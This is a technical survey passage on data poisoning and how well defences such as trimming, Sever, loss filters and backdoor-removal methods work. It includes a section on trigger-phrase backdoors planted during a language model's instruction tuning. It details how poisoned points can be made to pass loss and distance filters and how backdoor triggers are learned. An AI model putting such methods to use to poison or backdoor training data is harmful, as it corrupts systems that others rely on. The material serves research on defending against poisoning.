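In regression, validation on poisoned data can favor the wrong model. Suppose 96 of 100 validation responses are 0, and the other 4 are poisoned and equal 1. A trimmed model that correctly predicts 0 has a mean squared error of 0.0400. An untrimmed model that predicts 0.04 has an error of 0.0384, so validation selects the model that the poison has shifted. Müller and colleagues rejected ordinary validation because any split of the data may contain poison.

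Classification accuracy is safer because it counts each wrong label only once, however badly the prediction disagrees with it. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*, assume that errors depend only on the true class, that the correct label is the most common one in every class, and that a perfect classifier exists. They prove that the perfect classifier then also has the highest accuracy on noisy labels, namely 1 − ε. The true error of any other classifier is at most

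$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)-A}{\min_{i\ne j}(T_{ii}-T_{ij})},$$

where A is its accuracy on the noisy distribution.

With ten classes and 40% random errors, the highest possible noisy accuracy is 60%, and the denominator is 0.556. A classifier with a noisy accuracy of 55% therefore has a true error of at most 9%. If 45% of each class is mislabeled as the next class, the denominator is only 0.10, and a classifier five points below the maximum could have a true error of up to 50%. Sampling error in the validation set also matters more in this case. With 1,000 noisy examples, the measured accuracy can be almost five points too high at the 99% confidence level.

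The theorem does not apply when errors depend on the image. If most blurred trucks have the label "automobile", a model that repeats this mistake scores better in validation. *crowd-hpo* (2025) cites earlier work confirming that standard validation can mislead when errors are systematic and confined to part of the data.

*Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) recommends stopping training when accuracy on noisy validation data begins to fall. In the DRTiD results, this approach worked for ordinary training but failed for co-teaching. With ordinary training, the epoch with the highest noisy validation accuracy had a test accuracy of 59.4%, compared with 61.5% for the best epoch and an average of 46.4% for the last five. With co-teaching, the epoch chosen the same way had a test accuracy of 36.9%, compared with 48.2% for the best epoch and an average of 38.3% for the last five.

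### Minority classes

Rare classes can have high losses from the start of training. Suppose a network has so far learned only how common each label is. If 70% of the images are labeled "harmless mole" and 1% are labeled "melanoma", a correctly labeled melanoma has a loss of −log 0.01 = 4.6, while a melanoma mislabeled as a harmless mole has a loss of −log 0.7 = 0.36. Small-loss selection would keep the mislabeled image and discard the correctly labeled one, so the network would have fewer examples of the rare class to learn from.

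Ma and colleagues tested Co-teaching on DermaMNIST, a set of about 10,000 images of skin lesions in seven classes of very different sizes. They gave about 20% of the training images wrong labels, mostly ones that a trained network scored as plausible for the image. Co-teaching kept almost all the correctly labeled images of the largest class. For two smaller classes, it discarded every correctly labeled image early in training, and its accuracy on them was zero. The correctly labeled images in these two classes had higher losses than most mislabeled images.

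Co-teaching's overall accuracy was 73.1%, compared with 80.0% for ordinary training. With 50% wrong labels, co-teaching was more accurate overall (65.7% versus 55.4%), but it still did worse on most of the smaller classes.

Overall accuracy can hide such losses. Ma and colleagues also took a fairly balanced set of tissue images and removed images from some classes until the largest class was 100 times the size of the smallest. With 20% wrong labels, co-teaching reached 87.6% overall accuracy and ordinary training 82.5%, but co-teaching was worse on the minority classes. On the original set, co-teaching had been better in every class.

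Real label errors gave similar results. The DRTiD dataset divides diabetic eye disease into five stages, and community health workers assigned its training labels. Co-teaching was about as accurate as ordinary training on the first three stages but failed completely on the last two, severe and proliferative disease, where a missed diagnosis is most dangerous.

### Recovering hard examples

Hard examples of common classes can also have high losses, so a low fixed cutoff discards many correct labels and a high one admits many wrong labels. *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (Pan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) separates hard examples from mislabeled ones by tracking how the network's predictions change during training. If a picture of a dog is hard but correctly labeled, the predicted probability of "dog" may be low but usually rises faster than that of any other class. If the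 picture shows a cat mislabeled "dog", the probability of "cat" usually rises faster than that of "dog" early in training.

After each epoch, their method records the gap between the predicted probability of an example's given label and that of each other class. It applies the Mann–Kendall test, which compares every pair of epochs and counts how often the later gap is larger. After 30 epochs there are 435 pairs, and the later gap must be larger in at least 284 of them to pass at the 1% significance level. An example passes only if all its gaps pass. The method trains on these examples in addition to those that an existing selection rule accepts.

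On CIFAR-100, a two-group mixture fitted to the losses found 69.3% of the correct labels, averaged over four kinds of error. Adding confidence tracking raised this to 82.4% without making the selection noticeably less clean. Over eight tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, average accuracy rose from 76.9% to 78.5%. The largest gain was 3.6 points, on CIFAR-100 with 40% systematic errors. On real web images of food, the gains were at most about 0.2 points.

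CIFAR's classes are all the same size, so these tests do not show whether the method would keep the minority classes that co-teaching lost. The method also depends on the network learning correct labels faster than wrong ones, which is least reliable for rare classes.

### When the hardest examples are the most useful

*Hard Way, The Only Way* (Dohmatob, 2026) studies which examples to keep when every label is correct. A linear classifier with p inputs trains on n examples by minimizing squared loss. A separate rule rates an example as harder the closer it is to the boundary between the classes.

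If n is much larger than p and the selection rule can use the true boundary, it is best to keep only about 2p examples, from thin bands very close to the boundary. The error is then about 0.23p/n. With p = 100 and n = 100,000, the rule keeps about 200 examples and the error is about 0.023%. Training on all the data would give an error of about 0.76%, because with squared loss the easy examples far from the boundary distort the fit.

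The best share of points to keep depends on the task and the amount of data. When there are far fewer examples than inputs, the easiest examples are the most useful, and with a perfect selection rule it is best to keep about 54% of the data. For linear regression with ordinary noise and no systematic label errors, it is best to keep every point when there are far more examples than inputs.

Dohmatob measures difficulty without using the labels, whereas trimming ranks examples by a loss that depends on them. An example far from the boundary is easy by Dohmatob's measure but has a very high loss if its label is wrong. If only 1% of the 100,000 labels were wrong, 1,000 examples would be mislabeled, and the 200 examples with the highest losses would almost all be among them. Keeping hard examples therefore requires a measure of difficulty that wrong labels cannot raise.

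## Poisoned points that fit a linear model well

A defender who knows exactly how many points to discard can still discard the wrong ones. Trimming ranks points by their residuals, but a point's effect on a linear model depends on its residual multiplied by its input. A poisoned point with an extreme input can therefore have a small residual and still shift the model.

### Residual times input

In a least-squares fit, the pulls of all the points cancel, so the products rᵢxᵢ add up to zero. Separating the clean points from the planted ones gives an exact formula for the damage:

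$$\hat\theta-\theta_c=\Big(\sum_{\text{clean}}x_ix_i^\top\Big)^{-1}\sum_{\text{planted}}r_i\,x_i .$$

Here θ̂ is the poisoned model, θ_c is the fit to the clean points alone, and rᵢ is the residual of a planted point under the poisoned model.

Suppose a defender fits a line through the origin to data whose clean inputs have mean 0 and variance 1, with noise of standard deviation σ. An attacker plants 5% of the data at x = 3, 2σ above the true line. The fitted slope rises by 0.05 × 3 × 2σ / (0.95 + 0.05 × 9) = 0.21σ. This brings the line closer to the planted points and lowers their residual from 2σ to about 1.4σ. About 18% of the clean points have larger residuals than that, so if the defender discards the worst-fitted 5% of the data, only clean points are removed.

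The table shows what happens at other heights when both the inputs and the noise are normal and the dataset is very large.

| Height of the poison above the true line | Slope error of the first fit | Poison's residual in the first fit | Slope error after repeated 5% trims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1σ | 0.11σ | 0.7σ | 0.13σ |
| 2σ | 0.21σ | 1.4σ | 0.27σ |
| 2.5σ | 0.27σ | 1.7σ | 0.33σ |
| 4σ | 0.43σ | 2.7σ | about 0 |
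| 20σ | 2.14σ | 13.6σ | about 0 |

Trimming works perfectly against the crude attacks in the last two rows. In the first three rows, it increases the error because it discards the clean points that lie farthest from the shifted line. The damage is greatest at a height of about 3σ, where the final slope error reaches 0.40σ.

With the poison at 2σ, the trimmed loss per training point is 0.80σ² at the wrong slope and 0.87σ² at the true one. The exact least trimmed squares solution therefore keeps the poison too, so a better search for the minimum would not help.

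### When points close to the model do little harm

Jagielski and colleagues accept that TRIM may keep some poisoned points, but argue that these must lie close to the legitimate data and so contribute little to poisoning the model.

The formula above shows when this is true. Suppose m planted points survive the trimming, with residuals of at most τ and inputs of length at most B. Let λ be the smallest eigenvalue of Σxᵢxᵢᵀ over the clean points that also survive. Compared with a fit to those clean points alone, the planted points can shift the coefficients by at most

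$$\frac{m\,\tau\,B}{\lambda}.$$

The shift is small if the inputs are bounded, the noise is low enough to keep the cutoff τ small, and the clean data determine the model well in every direction. In the example with the poison at 2σ, the final slope error of 0.27σ raises the mean squared prediction error by only 7%. The error matters more to anyone who needs the slope itself, because ordinary least squares on 1,000 clean points would typically be wrong by about 0.03σ, and collecting more data does not reduce the error from the poison.

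An experiment in *Reduced Cost Influence Functions for Predict-then-Optimize under Noisy Data* supports the reassuring view. A regression model predicted costs, and an optimizer used the predictions to make decisions. The adversary changed 30% of the training labels, each by roughly the smallest amount that would change the best decision for that example, up to a limit. Ordinary regression with no defense did about as well as regression on clean labels. On random problems, the average excess cost of its decisions was 0.352, compared with 0.351 for clean labels. On route planning, it was 1.241, compared with 1.242. However, the adversary could not change the inputs and chose each label change separately, so the changes did not combine to push the model in one direction.

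The argument is weaker in high dimensions because an input vector can be long without any unusual entries. Suppose a model has 400 independent inputs, each with variance 1, and far more training points than inputs. An attacker plants 5% of the data at a single input vector whose entries are all 1 or −1. Each entry is ordinary, but the vector has length 20 and all the planted points share its direction. If the planted responses are 20σ above the true model, the first fit moves so far toward them that their residual falls to 0.9σ, below the 1.4σ residual of a typical clean point. Repeated 5% trims leave all the poison in the data and end with a coefficient error of 0.97σ, which nearly doubles the mean squared prediction error.

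In this case the exact trimmed solution would discard the poison. The failure comes from the starting model, which masks the planted points.

Poison is even more dangerous in regions with few clean points. Suppose a yes-or-no input marks a rare disease. Genuine patients with the disease make up 1% of the data, and an attacker adds fake ones that make up another 4%, with responses 5σ too high. The first fit overestimates the disease's effect by 4σ, so the fake patients have residuals of σ and the genuine ones have residuals of about −4σ. A 5% trim discards nearly all the genuine patients and keeps the fake ones, and the next fit is wrong by about 5σ. The exact solution is just as wrong here, because the fake patients, though only 4% of the whole dataset, outnumber genuine ones four to one among the points marked as having the disease.

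### Attacks that plan for the filter

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested how well filters protect a linear classifier from an attacker who expects them. They used five filters, each of which discards the 5% of points in each class that look most anomalous by its own measure:

- distance from the average of the class;
- distance from that average along the line joining the two class averages;
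- loss under a model trained on all the data;
- distance from a low-dimensional subspace that contains most of the data;
- distance from the fifth-nearest neighbor.

The attacker could add poisoned points numbering 3% of the clean points, and could choose both their inputs and their labels. The attacker also knew the clean training data, the test data and the defender's training procedure.

Koh and colleagues searched for the most harmful points that the filters would accept, whereas earlier attacks had mostly tried to do as much damage as possible to an undefended model. To pass the loss filter, two of their three attacks start from a wrong model that makes many mistakes on test data but still fits most of the clean training data. The attacker then plants points that this wrong model fits well and that draw training toward it. If the attack succeeds, the trained model is close to the wrong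 one, so the planted points have low loss.

The planted points also sit close together, which defeats the nearest-neighbor filter and makes the model more likely to fit them, since fitting one means fitting them all. Koh and colleagues prove that two distinct points, one in each class, can reproduce the effect of any larger set on a two-class support vector machine or logistic regression, provided the region the filter accepts is fixed and convex.

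The main tests used support vector machines, which are linear classifiers, to sort 4,137 Enron emails into spam and non-spam and 25,000 IMDB film reviews into positive and negative. The poison raised the test error from 3% to 24% on the emails and from 12% to 29% on the reviews. Koh and colleagues ran each filter separately and reported the result for the one that did best against the attack, so the error with the loss filter was at least this high.

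Older attacks failed against the same filters, so a defense can look excellent when tested with attacks that are not designed to evade it. One older attack repeatedly adds the highest-loss point that the other filters would accept. With the loss filter in place, it reached only 10.0% error on the emails, but it reached 23.7% once Koh and colleagues also required the planted points to have low loss under the wrong model. Another older attack, which moves each planted point separately in the most harmful direction, could not raise the error above 11% against the loss filter or the subspace filter.

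The loss filter was also the hardest of the five to evade reliably. Koh and colleagues designed attacks for one training procedure, then changed the procedure by either stopping after a single pass through the data or switching to logistic loss. The attacks still worked against the other four filters, but the loss filter greatly reduced the damage. Its ranking depends on the trained model, so an attacker who predicts the wrong model also misjudges which points will have low loss. Hiding the test data helped less, reducing the error caused by the strongest attack from 23.7% to 19.0%.

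The attacks were less effective on images of two handwritten digits and on photographs of dogs and fish. On images of all ten digits, the error with the loss filter rose from 7.5% to 13.7%. Koh and colleagues suspect that the text datasets are more vulnerable because they have more inputs and a linear boundary separates their classes less cleanly, but they leave the question open.

### One round of filtering or many

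Koh and colleagues call their loss filter similar to TRIM, but their filter ranks the points only once, using a model trained on all the data, while TRIM ranks them again after every refit. Ranking again can help if the first round removes at least part of the poison, because the refitted model is then closer to the true model and the remaining poison fits it less well.

In *Sever*, Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018) observed this effect with a different filter. In 6 of 48 attacks on the Enron emails with 3% poison, two rounds of filtering left a high error, up to 13.5%. The first model had classified some planted emails correctly, so they had no loss and no influence on the model. The filter could detect them only after it had removed others. With three rounds, the error was at most 7.4% in all six attacks.

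Repeating the filtering does not help if the first round removes only clean points, as in the example with the poison at 2σ. Diakonikolas and colleagues tested repeated loss filtering for ridge regression on simulated data with 500 inputs and a drug-discovery dataset with 410. They ran four rounds, each discarding half as many points as the attacker had planted. The planted points drew the model toward predicting zero everywhere, and their losses were well within the range of the clean points' losses. Most of the simpler filters, a group that included the loss filter, did worse than no filter.

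On simulated classification data with 1.5% of points poisoned, the error was above 30% after two rounds of loss filtering, compared with 5.8% without poison.

Koh and colleagues' result therefore applies in principle to repeated loss filtering, though their figures may not. In their tests a discarded point could not return, whereas TRIM ranks all the points again in each round. Re-ranking helps only if the model improves enough for TRIM to restore clean points and remove poisoned ones. The low-residual attacks by Carnerero-Cano and colleagues made most regression defenses worse than no defense, which suggests that the model often does not improve enough. An attack planned for a single round may still fail against several, because the later models differ from the one the attacker expected.

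### Ranking points by their gradients

Sever, the method that Diakonikolas and colleagues propose, ranks points by their pull instead of their loss. For squared loss, a point's gradient is its residual times its input, up to a constant factor. The method repeats four steps:

1. Train the model on the current data.
2. Compute the gradient gᵢ of each point's loss and subtract the average gradient ḡ.
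3. Find the direction v in which the gradients vary most.
4. Give each point the score ((gᵢ − ḡ)ᵀv)² and remove the points with the highest scores.

In the example with one input and the poison at 2σ, each planted point has a pull of 3 × 1.4σ, or about 4.1σ. Only about 1% of the clean points have a stronger pull, whereas 18% have a larger residual. Cutting the 6% or so of points with the strongest pull would therefore remove all the poison.

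The direction v matters when there are many inputs. With 400 inputs, the planted gradients are about 18σ long, shorter than a typical clean one at 28σ, so ranking by length would keep the poison. But the planted gradients all point the same way, and along that direction they still measure 18σ, while the clean ones, which point in all directions, typically measure about 2σ.

Diakonikolas and colleagues prove error bounds for Sever when an adversary sees the data and replaces any share ε of the points. For linear regression, if the noise is independent with variance 1 and the clean inputs have bounded variance and fourth moments, the coefficient error is at most of order √ε. This bound does not grow with the number of inputs, p, but it requires on the order of p⁵/ε² training points, which is a billion for ten inputs and ε = 1%, ignoring constants. For logistic regression and support vector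 machines, about p/ε points are enough, but the guarantee is weaker because the average loss can exceed the minimum by an amount of order ε^(1/4), or 0.32 at ε = 1%.

In practice, Sever worked with far less data. The table compares it with the simpler filters and a random-subset method.

| Data | Poison | No poison | Other methods | Sever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug discovery, mean squared error | 10% | 1.23 | 1.51 to 2.33 | 1.42 |
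| Enron emails, test error | 1% | 3% | 13.4% to 20.5% | 7.3% |

The 7.3% error comes from the attack that did the most damage to Sever, so it does not depend on an attacker who overlooked the defense. It is more than twice the error without poison. An attacker can still do some harm with gradients no larger than the clean ones.

The practical version replaces the proof's stopping rule with a fixed number of rounds and a fixed share of points to remove in each, so the user again has to estimate ε. Each round requires computing the main direction of variation among all the gradients, which is easy for a linear model but demanding for a large network. For the CIFAR-10 network that Zhang and colleagues trained on random labels, storing a full gradient for every training image would take about 330 gigabytes at four bytes per number.

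### Filtering the inputs first

A defender can also restrict the inputs before fitting, which limits B in the formula for the damage. The simplest way is to fix a range for each input, but this does not stop the attack with 400 inputs, where every entry is within the normal range.

Pensia and colleagues instead remove points until the remaining inputs vary by about the expected amount in every direction. In the example with 400 inputs, the planted points raise the variance in one direction from 1 to about 20, which is easy to detect. In the example with one input, they raise it only from 1 to 1.4, which is suspicious only if one knows that the clean variance is 1. The sharpest guarantees therefore require knowing the covariance of the clean inputs.

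*On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples* (Adil, Błasiok and colleagues, 2026) studies how much harder the problem is when the covariance of the clean inputs is unknown. The inputs are normally distributed, and the adversary can replace whole points. The difficulty depends on κ, the ratio of the largest to the smallest variance in any direction. The table compares the paper's method with two earlier types of algorithm. The last two columns give values for p = 1,000 inputs, ε = 5% and κ = 4, ignoring constants. The numbers of points also ignore logarithmic factors.

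| Method | Points needed | Error | Points in the example | Error in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower methods, any κ | p²/ε² | σε log(1/ε) | 400 million | 0.15σ |
| Earlier fast methods, εκ² at most about 1 | p/ε | σκ√ε | 20,000 | 0.89σ |
| Adil and colleagues, εκ at most about 1 | p/ε⁴ | σ√(εκ) | 160 million | 0.45σ |

The new method's running time is nearly proportional to the size of the dataset when κ and ε are fixed. The method needs fewer points than the slower methods only if the number of inputs, p, is larger than about 1/ε², which is 400 at ε = 5% and 10,000 at ε = 1%.

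Adil and colleagues also show that much of this may be unavoidable. They extend the p² lower bound for an unknown covariance to larger values of κ, showing that efficient algorithms that use the data only through averages need roughly p² points to get the error far below σ√(εκ). Another of their results suggests that if εκ is large and there are too few points, no efficient algorithm can do much better than setting every coefficient to zero.

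These results indicate that no fast filter is likely to match the accuracy of training on clean data when an attacker can choose the inputs and the defender does not know what clean inputs look like. The results are not specific to trimming.

Filtering the inputs also discards good leverage points, which would have made the fit more precise. *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* (2026) studies an adversary who can corrupt only the responses. The paper's estimator achieves its error rate by relying on points with extreme inputs instead of trimming them.

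### Certified bounds on the damage

Instead of testing known attacks, a defender can try to calculate the worst that any attack could do. Koh and colleagues describe a method that Steinhardt, Koh and Liang developed in 2017 for classifiers with a convex loss. Suppose a fixed filter accepts only points in a region F and discards no clean points, and the attacker adds a planted points per clean point. If the model has no penalty on its coefficients, its average loss on the clean data after training is at most

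$$\min_\theta\Big\{\frac1n\sum_{\text{clean}}\ell_i(\theta)+a\max_{(x,y)\in F}\ell(\theta;x,y)\Big\}.$$

The bound holds because training minimizes the total loss, so the trained model's loss on the clean and planted points together cannot exceed any other model θ's. No accepted point can have a higher loss under θ than the maximum over F. If some model has an average clean loss of 0.05 and a loss of at most 3 on every accepted point, then 3% poison cannot raise the trained model's average clean loss above 0.05 + 0.03 × 3 = 0.14.

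Such a bound covers attacks not yet invented. It was low enough to be useful for the two-digit images and for the photographs of dogs and fish, but not for the Enron emails or the film reviews. Koh and colleagues' attacks later did the most damage on those two text datasets. The bound applies to the clean training loss, so it is informative about new data only if the training set is large enough to represent them.

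The method does not yet cover loss-based filters, because the region F must be fixed in advance and a loss filter accepts points according to a model that the poison has already influenced. Koh and colleagues leave open whether the bound can be extended to such filters. TRIM's theorem does not require a fixed region, but it covers only the exact trimmed solution and bounds the error only on the clean points that the solution keeps.

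If a classifier directly minimized its number of training mistakes, planted points equal to 3% of the clean data could raise its error on the clean training data by at most three percentage points, because each planted point counts as only one mistake. Koh and colleagues' attack added far more on the emails, 21 percentage points. But minimizing mistakes directly is computationally hard, even approximately, so classifiers minimize a convex loss instead. The usual convex losses have no upper limit, so a planted point can count for much more than one mistake. A loss that levels off, such as the Welsch loss, would limit this effect, but an attacker could try to push the training into a bad local minimum.

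## Backdoor poisons and the order in which networks learn

Neural networks can also fit poisoned examples better than clean ones, and some backdoors make this very likely. In most backdoor attacks on image classifiers, the poisoned images contain a trigger and have the label of the attacker's target class. Until the network learns the trigger, an image of a horse with the trigger and the label "bird" has a high loss, like an ordinary label error. Afterward, the same image has a loss near zero, so trimming can remove it only if it ranks the data before the network learns the trigger.

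### Two experiments with opposite findings

Shen and Sanghavi tested iterative trimmed loss minimization (ITLM) on CIFAR-10 with 250 poisoned images (5% of the target class and 0.5% of the training set), each marked with a small watermark. They discarded the 2% of images with the highest losses, using four rounds of training with early stopping and then one full round.

After ordinary training, the trigger worked on 96.3% to 98.1% of test images, depending on the classes and the watermark. With ITLM, it worked on 0.1% to 1.3%, and accuracy on normal images changed by at most about half a percentage point. Early in training, the network was less accurate on the poisoned images than on the clean ones. Early stopping was essential, and Shen and Sanghavi report poor results without it. The defense also discarded little clean data. If the 1,000 discarded images included all the poison, only 750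 of them were clean.

Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, observed the reverse. They poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks. In every case, the average loss of the poisoned images fell faster than that of the clean ones during the first few epochs. For six of the attacks it was almost zero after two epochs. Their defense therefore treats the images with the lowest losses as suspects:

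1. Train for 20 epochs with a modified loss that pushes an image's loss back up whenever it falls below 0.5.
2. Set aside the 1% of images with the lowest losses.
3. Train on all the data for another 60 epochs to recover accuracy.
4. For the last 20 epochs, keep lowering the loss on the other images but raise it on the suspects, so that the network unlearns the link between the trigger and the target class.

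On average across ten attacks, the defense reduced trigger success from 97.7% to 7.7%, and accuracy on normal images rose from 83.6% to 84.8%. When the data contained no poison, it lowered accuracy by 0.7 points.

Much of the first step's accuracy comes from the modified loss. When Li and colleagues used it in a test with a small patch as the trigger, all the suspects were poisoned. With the ordinary loss, only 26% were, compared with the 10% expected from a random selection. Under the ordinary loss, many clean images also have very low losses by the 20th epoch. The modified loss keeps the losses of most clean images near 0.5, while those of the poisoned images fall below it.

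Unlearning also requires finding far fewer of the poisoned images than filtering does. When Li and colleagues discarded the most suspect 1% of the data and retrained from scratch, the trigger still worked every time, because about nine tenths of the poisoned images remained. Discarding 20% of the data reduced trigger success to 11.2%.

### Why both can be true

The two experiments used very different amounts of poison. Ten percent of CIFAR-10 is 5,000 images, as many as a whole class contains. Images of real birds vary, but the poisoned images all share a trigger and a label, so their gradients reinforce each other. Shen and Sanghavi's test used only 250 poisoned images, which made this combined gradient about one twentieth as strong, and it had about 20 correctly labeled images of the original class for every poisoned one.

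*BackdoorBench* (2024), a large comparison of attacks and defenses, supports this explanation. The gradients of poisoned images were larger than those of clean images and much more closely aligned with each other. Loss usually fell faster on poisoned images than on clean ones, especially with more poison or a stronger trigger. But when only 0.1% of the data was poisoned, the poisoned images were too few to dominate the updates.

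How quickly a network learns a backdoor also depends on the trigger. In *BackdoorBench*, networks learned images with a small patch more slowly than clean ones, although the backdoor eventually worked. This may be because data augmentation, which randomly alters images during training, can spoil a small patch. Li and colleagues did not use augmentation when they measured the losses, and their network learned the same kind of attack within two epochs.

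The amount of poison alone therefore does not determine the order. With 1% poison (500 images, only twice as many as Shen and Sanghavi used), Li and colleagues' defense still reduced trigger success to between 0% and 13.4% for six attacks. Li and colleagues fairly object that the ITLM experiment covered only a simple type of attack. But tests with 10% poison favor their own method, because an attacker would have little reason to plant that much and make the poison easier to find. In another of their experiments, four of the six attacks already worked almost every time with 0.5%.

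Both defenses depend on when the defender measures the loss. ITLM must rank the images before the network learns the trigger, while a defense that flags low-loss images must wait until the network has learned it. After long training, almost every image has a low loss, so neither ranking is reliable.

### When small-loss selection concentrates the poison

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 examples, of which 100 are poisoned, and the poisoned examples have the lowest losses. Small-loss selection with β = 20% discards 2,000 examples, all of them clean. The 100 poisoned examples are now among 8,000, so their share has risen from 1% to 1.25%. In general, if the selection discards only clean examples, the poisoned share rises from ε to

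$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\beta}.$$

A method that discards 45% of the data, as co-teaching does when the estimated rate of wrong labels is 45%, would raise the poisoned share from 1% to 1.8%. The increase does not compound in ITLM, because ITLM ranks the whole dataset again in each round.

The higher share of poison may do little additional harm. Souly and colleagues found that whether a backdoor in a language model worked depended largely on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share, and the selection leaves that number unchanged. The larger problem is that the defender has discarded a fifth of the data without removing any poison.

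### Defenses that use both ends of the ranking

A defender can also concentrate the poison on purpose. In *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Zhao and Wressnegger (2025) train a model to be as strongly backdoored as possible and use it to find the poisoned images. Their method, HARVEY, first trains an ordinary network for 20 epochs and selects the half of the data with the lowest losses. If 10% of the data is poisoned and all of it is in that half, 20% of that half is poisoned.

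HARVEY then trains a new network on the low-loss half and makes it unlearn the high-loss half. This network fits the poison well and most clean images badly, so it separates the two better than the first network did. HARVEY repeats the process with the new ranking, and the split becomes stable after about ten rounds. By then the network also fits many clean images of the target class, so HARVEY uses an earlier version to recover them. Finally, it trains a fresh network on all the images it has classified as clean.

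Zhao and Wressnegger rank the images by reverse cross-entropy, which is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives to the image's label. Like the measure in Jo-SNC, it ranks examples in the same order as ordinary cross-entropy, but its fixed range makes it easier to set a cutoff.

HARVEY reduced trigger success to below 2% in the worst case, across three types of network and several datasets. The tests used high poisoning rates, with 10% of the data poisoned in five of the six attacks and at least half of the target class in the sixth. HARVEY also depends on the first ranking. If most of the poisoned images were still in the high-loss half, as Shen and Sanghavi's results suggest can happen early in training, the next network would unlearn the poison and fit mainly easy clean images.

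*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) describes a related defense that adds a branch to the network to learn the backdoor so that the main part does not. The branch learned the backdoor faster and more effectively with more poison, and the defense worked even when half of the data was poisoned. With 1% poison, accuracy on normal images was lower for two of the attacks because the branch did not reliably distinguish a weak backdoor from clean patterns that are also easy to learn.

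Another approach is to make the poisoned images look mislabeled again. *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* (2022) first trains most of the network without labels, so it cannot yet link the trigger to the target class. An image of a horse with a trigger should then have features similar to those of other horses, so its label "bird" should fit badly when the last layers learn the labels. A method designed for label errors can then identify these images. This restores the condition that small-loss selection needs, but only if the attacker has changed the labels.

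### Poisons with correct-looking labels

In a clean-label attack, a poisoned image labeled "bird" does show a bird. The network can fit the label from the bird's normal features before it learns the trigger, so the image may never have a high loss. With enough poison in the data, its loss may even be unusually low. *DLP* (2024) reports that a network learned both changed-label and clean-label poisons earlier than clean data when 10% of the data was poisoned.

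In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) tested how reliably low loss identifies poisoned images. They trained a network on poisoned CIFAR-10 for five epochs and kept the 100 highest-loss images in each class, assuming that poisoned images have low losses. The table shows what share of the images selected from the attacked class were clean.

| Type of poison | Random selection | Highest early loss |
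|---|---|---|
| Changed labels, no trigger | 83.3% | 69.0% |
| Small patch with changed labels | 66.7% | 67.0% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 90% | 82.0% |
| Clean-label attack without a trigger | 90% | 92.4% |

The rule did worse than random selection for changed labels, as one would expect, and also for the clean-label backdoor. With the backdoor, 18% of the selected images were poisoned, compared with 10% of the class, so some poisoned images had high losses early in training. Reversing the rule would not help much, because discarding the 100 selected images would remove only 18 of about 500 poisoned ones.

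People had even more trouble when the labels looked correct. In the same paper, inspectors from data-labeling companies missed about 8% of the poisoned images when only the labels were wrong, but more than 86% when the attacker had changed only the images. The second rate is close to guessing, since 10% of the images were poisoned.

Zeng and colleagues use the loss differently, looking for a split of the data such that a model trained on one part has a high loss on the other. The model cannot lower its loss on poisoned images in the second part by memorizing them, because it never trains on that part. The method selected a completely clean subset under a wide range of attacks. It is meant to find a small set of trustworthy examples for other defenses, which is easier than removing all the poison.

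### Which poisons make an attack work

In *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) argue that a defender does not need to find every poisoned example. They mainly studied attacks that make a network misclassify one chosen image. The attacker slightly alters up to 1% of the training images and leaves their labels correct. The attack works only if training on these images changes the network in much the same way as training on the chosen image with the wrong label would.

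Small alterations achieve this for only some images. Yang and colleagues searched for the smallest group of poisoned images that could, on its own, make the attack succeed. When the network trained from scratch, this group contained 8% of the poisoned images, or about 40 of 500. When training changed only the last layer of a pretrained network, it contained about 90%, because the attacker had far fewer parameters to account for.

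These effective poisons did not have the highest losses, so discarding the highest-loss images during training removed mostly clean ones and left too many effective poisons in the data. But early in training, the gradients of the effective poisons became unlike each other and unlike those of other images in their class. EPIC, the method Yang and colleagues propose, therefore looks for images with isolated gradients. Every few epochs, it chooses a set of representative images in each class and assigns every other image to the representative with the most similar gradient. It then drops the representatives with no other images assigned to them.

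| Attack and training | Attack success without and with EPIC | Accuracy without and with EPIC |
|---|---|---|
| One chosen image, from scratch | 45% → 1% | 95.0% → 90.3% |
| Clean-label backdoor, from scratch | 78.5% → 11.6% | 94.4% → 88.3% |
| One chosen image, last layer only | 86% → 1% | 94.7% → 94.8% |

The defense is effective, but it lowers accuracy by about five or six points when networks train from scratch. A milder setting reduced the first attack's success rate to 2.3% and kept accuracy at 92.5%.

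Poisoned examples are not always isolated. According to *BackdoorBench*, images that share a trigger have unusually similar gradients, so EPIC might treat a large group of them as a normal part of the class. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could evade EPIC with effective poisons whose gradients form a cluster. They expect such poisons to require a great deal of computation, but they did not test this.

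### Loss as a signal in language models

Loss ranking can also find poison in language models, but it may work well only for a short period during training. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) describes an experiment in which a 3-billion-parameter model learned to follow instructions from about 5,000 examples. In 100 of them, a negative text contained a trigger phrase and was labeled "positive". The table shows how much of the training data a defender would have to discard, starting with the highest-loss examples, to remove half of the poison.

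| When the loss was measured | Training data discarded |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 22.4% |
| After two epochs | 6.3% |
| After six epochs | 53.2% |

Random discarding would require 50%, so the ranking was slightly worse than chance after six epochs. The pretrained model gave a useful ranking before fine-tuning, probably because it could recognize some of the negative texts. After two epochs it had learned the task better but had not learned most of the poison.

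Discarding the worst-fitted 6.3% of training examples and retraining reduced trigger success to 35.2%, compared with 92.8% for the same amount of poison without a defense. Validation accuracy fell by 3.0 points. Stopping the original training after two epochs reduced trigger success more, to 21.4%, but lowered validation accuracy by 4.5 points, so filtering was not clearly better than early stopping. Larger models learned the trigger in fewer epochs, which probably leaves less time to find the poison by its loss.

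The attacker's choice of output may also matter. Souly and colleagues' backdoors produce gibberish, which remains hard to predict even after a model has learned when to produce it, so documents that contain it should keep a high loss. A backdoor that produces fluent text would not have this weakness.

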